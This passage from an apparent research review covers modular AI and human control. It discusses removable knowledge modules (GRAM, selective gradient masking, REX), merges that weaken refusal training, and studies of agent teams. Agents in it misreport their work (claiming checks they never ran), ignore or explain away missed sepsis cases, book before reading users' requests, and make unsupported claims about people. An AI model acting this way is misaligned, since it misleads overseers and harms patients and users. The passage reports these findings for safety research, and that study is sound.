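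A model may also be unable to report much of its own processing. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing, according to a summary of their July 2026 paper in RSS Parrot's copy of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed. If that is true of other models, a team of agents could send accurate messages that still leave out the process that caused a mistake.

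Messages can also be inaccurate. A module may write "I checked the policy" without having checked it, or give a reason that played no part in its choice. Developers can check some statements against the module's tool-use records. They can also change a message and see whether the receiving module acts differently, which tests whether the message matters but not whether it is complete. Agents trained as a team only to succeed at their task might also learn abbreviations or wording that people can't follow.

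An MoE's routing record shows which experts ran. Wang and colleagues suggest looking more closely if EMO answers a mathematics question with experts it normally uses for creative writing. The model doesn't write this record as an explanation, so the record can't be wrong in the way a message can. But it shows nothing more than which experts ran, and the researchers haven't tested it as a warning system.

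To find out what happened inside a module, an inspector still has to examine its neurons. Ten specialists trained from different random weights would need ten sets of neuron descriptions. Describing them may take much less work if all ten come from the same base model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, which means many of the base model's descriptions could remain valid. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

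## Tests of control by module removal and by division of work

Control here means people's ability to limit what an AI system can do, to correct it, and to hold someone responsible for what it does. Modules have helped most with limiting what a system can do. In recent experiments, researchers trained a single model and then removed one field of knowledge from it, with a modest loss in its other abilities. Dividing work among several agents has been less successful, because teams of agents that behave well individually often make worse choices than one agent working alone.

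### Modules that a developer can switch off

A vaccine researcher needs a model that knows virology, but most users don't, and a few might misuse that knowledge. A developer could filter virology out of the training data, but the researcher would then need a separate model. To serve five groups of users with different needs this way, the developer would have to train five models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get the same result from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules to every feed-forward layer of a dense model, one for each restricted field. The ordinary feed-forward network, called the core, runs on every token. The layer's output is

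*y* = *E*₁(*x*) + Σ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*₁ is the core, *E*ᵢ is the module for field *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. Labels on the training data decide which parts run and which parts change:

- On a batch of general text, the core runs and training updates it. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core works about equally well with or without modules.
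- On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only half the time.

When training ends, an operator can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for the vaccine researcher.

Roland and colleagues measure what a model has kept or lost by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's full training needed to reach the same loss. For example, if an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology is 3.0 after 6,000 steps, a GRAM model with a virology loss of 3.0 has a compute ratio of 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for permitted fields and 0 for removed ones.

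The researchers first trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which they treated as restricted. Each version of the model was allowed at most one restricted topic.

| Method | General topics | Permitted topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

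Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. GRAM therefore removed about as much as filtering did. When the researchers briefly retrained the models on the removed topics, the unlearned model recovered almost completely, while GRAM resisted relearning them about as well as filtering did.

The results also show a conflict between transfer and removal, because letting restricted stories update the core improved the whole model, including the abilities that the researchers wanted to remove. When restricted stories never updated the core, the compute ratios were 0.90 for general topics, 0.88 for permitted topics and 0.69 for removed ones. When restricted stories always updated the core, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89.

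### GRAM on larger models

In a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. They wanted five versions, one with general knowledge only and four that each added one restricted field. GRAM closely matched separate models trained on filtered data on general, permitted and removed knowledge. Filtering took five full training runs, while GRAM used the compute of one. GRAM also stores about 1 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for five separate models.

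LoRA adapters trained on a frozen general model gave the same fivefold saving and did about as well as GRAM. GRAM worked better when an operator wanted several restricted fields at once, because it kept its permitted abilities with all four modules on, whereas adding several adapters together usually made the model worse.

GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers hid half the labels, the compute ratio for removed knowledge was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. Filtering and adapters treat unlabelled virology papers as general text, so the core learns from them. In GRAM, unlabelled text can update every part of the model. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar papers.

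They then repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, removal became more complete and harder to reverse, while general and permitted abilities changed little. One possible reason is that small models learn mostly general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn details found only in specialised papers.

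The evidence is weaker for the largest models. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and a change in how they combined gradients inflated GRAM's score for permitted virology at 5 billion. They measured loss rather than performance on practical tasks, and they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation.

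GRAM is better evidence for removable parts inside a generalist than for separate specialists, because all the fields train together and share attention layers and a large core. The researchers also tested DEMix, an older design with a separate expert for each domain and no shared core network. On the children's stories, DEMix's compute ratio was only 0.25 for general topics and 0.18 for permitted ones, because each expert had to relearn basic language from its own share of the data.

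### Reserved neurons and removable experts

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, which reserves a few neurons and attention heads in each layer of an ordinary network instead of adding modules. Text labelled as belonging to the restricted field updates only the reserved part. Training turns off the reserved part for some of the other text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text updates the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

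The researchers used selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the stricter one. Reaching a given loss on general text took 5 to 6% more compute than with ordinary training. The removal was about as hard to reverse as with strict filtering, and much harder than with a standard unlearning method.

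The method also tolerates labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish module, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, however, and the researchers expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

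GRAM and selective gradient masking both have to start in pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead move hazardous knowledge within an MoE model that someone has already trained. The existing experts in such models rarely match whole subjects, so the method, REX, adds eight new ones to every layer:

1. It copies the experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does, and weakens the originals.
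2. It trains the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind to the right group.
3. It removes the new experts and applies a light unlearning method to the knowledge that remains.
4. It puts the new experts back for ordinary fine-tuning, then removes them again to make the public version. Authorised users get the complete model.

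Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models. The next table gives results before the final fine-tuning. The hazard scores come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25. MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Model and field | Hazard score, original | With new experts | New experts removed | MMLU, original | MMLU, new experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
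| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 71.9 |

Removing cybersecurity reduced general knowledge slightly, and removing biology reduced it more. More than half the MMLU loss from removing biology was in biology and health questions, so a public model without hazardous biology may also be less useful to a medical student. Gemma's score on school mathematics fell much further, from 71.4 to 53.6, after cybersecurity was removed, though fine-tuning later raised it to 69.9.

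On Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3, and the unlearning step lowered it further to 29.6. Removing the same number of old experts at random had almost no effect, so the new experts did hold some of the hazardous knowledge, but much of it remained elsewhere.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the public versions had lower hazard scores in all six tests than models treated with any usable unlearning method. Some hazardous knowledge returned, most noticeably Intern-S2's biology knowledge. REX is therefore less complete than never teaching the model the material, but a developer can apply it to a large existing model without repeating pretraining.

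### Whether merging keeps safety training

Merging specialists into one set of weights leaves no module to switch off, and it can weaken what the specialists learned about safety. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) merged a specialist trained to refuse harmful requests with specialists in other skills. When models with 4 billion parameters were merged by simple averaging, the result refused at most 25% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. Task arithmetic reached 50%, and TIES, which discards small and conflicting weight changes, reached 68.5%. A method that selected specialists by their effect on accuracy reached only 23%, probably because it sometimes left out the safety specialist. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore choose a merged model that has lost most of its safety training.

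Merging doesn't always remove safety training. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, one trained to refuse harmful prompts and the other to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. With all four merging methods, refusal survived and classification mostly disappeared. Refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as classification training, so it dominated the merge. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much the behaviour matters, so developers need to test each safety behaviour again after merging.

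A merge can also weaken safe behaviour without adding dangerous knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing got worse, while scores on hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk when the base model is already public, but this doesn't cover a company that keeps its base model private.

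Merging can repair safety training too. Fine-tuning a model on mathematics or medicine often weakens its refusals, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) restores them by merging selected layers with those of a safer model. On Llama 3.1, the merged model gave harmful answers less often than the original model and was slightly more accurate at mathematics than the fine-tuned one. Developers can also subtract the weight changes associated with an unwanted behaviour such as toxic writing. As *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they must first fine-tune a model to show that behaviour, so they must know in advance what to remove.

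### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Safety training can also fail to carry over when the models stay separate. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues) found that teams of AI agents could achieve more than a single agent but behave less safely. To investigate why, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

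In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

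With all five models, the team's programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. It was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with the other two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

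Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer in a team worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When agents in teams noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Across all five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

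That analysis is correlational. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour after being told how each program had performed, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

The experiments with changes to the team are stronger evidence. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system. A group chat helped some models with the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined two changes:

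- The manager made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file.
- The manager wrote a document that set out the safety requirements before dividing the work.

With both changes, teams caught about as many sepsis cases as a single agent did, or more. In the news task, they came close to the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6, where the team remained 8 points behind. The lead made testing and repairs more common, while the document seems to have made the agents generally more cautious. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

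### A separate agent for each user

Unlike agents in a company's team, agents that represent different people may not share a goal, even when each behaves reasonably. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The next table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result when the agents could message one another. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

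| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that made the final booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent booked before reading it. Agents also overrode one another's choices and made unsupported claims about people, though Paliskara and colleagues didn't establish that this caused the poor results.

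Larger groups did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. More communication didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still share information through patients' notes.

Most of these failures had a remedy, but each remedy suited only its own setting. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 agents' success at the clinic to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. For group bookings, a rule built into the platform worked better than a leader. When the platform blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns of failed cases, compared with 46% without the rule. Rival companies or strangers may not accept a shared coordinator,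 because it has to see every user's requests and decide whose matter most.

Similar agents can also fail together without exchanging messages. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents based on GPT models chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, most agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Testing a single agent wouldn't reveal this delay, because it arises only when many agents make the same choice.

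### What people can test and who answers for it

A monolithic model is easier to test in one respect, because the developer can examine exactly what it will release. Each removable module doubles the number of possible versions, so four modules give 16 versions and 20 give more than a million. A developer would have to offer only a few approved combinations and test those. However, anyone who gets past the safeguards of an ordinary monolithic model, or steals its weights, has access to all of its abilities. A modular model released without its virology module exposes less, provided that the developer protects the complete version.

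Quirke and colleagues argue that dividing a task among models also improves control. A supervisor can inspect a plan before other models carry it out, no single model controls the whole process, and the operator can replace a model that proves untrustworthy. Many of these advantages don't require separately trained specialists. An operator can run two copies of the same generalist, giving one access to medical records and letting only the other send messages. Unlike removing a module, this restricts each copy's access to data and tools without reducing what it knows.

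Narrow permissions can fail to prevent misuse if someone combines the parts. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people used two individually safe models together for harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each agent separately isn't enough to make the whole system responsible. A developer therefore has to test the assembled system, and retest it after replacing a part.

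Responsibility is harder to assign when the parts come from different companies. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a legal writer, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, while real products increasingly pass work to agents from several providers. An article on AIhub calls the result an accountability vacuum, because no one controls every step leading to a harm and the agents may act too fast for people to intervene. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might send the wrong dose to another company's drug-safety agent. The second agent could answer correctly for the dose it received, and each company could show that its product had passed its tests.

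The success of a safety lead in agent teams suggests that the hospital or its main supplier could take responsibility for the complete system. This would work only if the hospital or supplier could inspect, change or switch off the other companies' agents, which those companies may not allow. The developer of a monolithic model already has that access, but a hospital that connects the model to its own records and tools would still share responsibility for what the model does.
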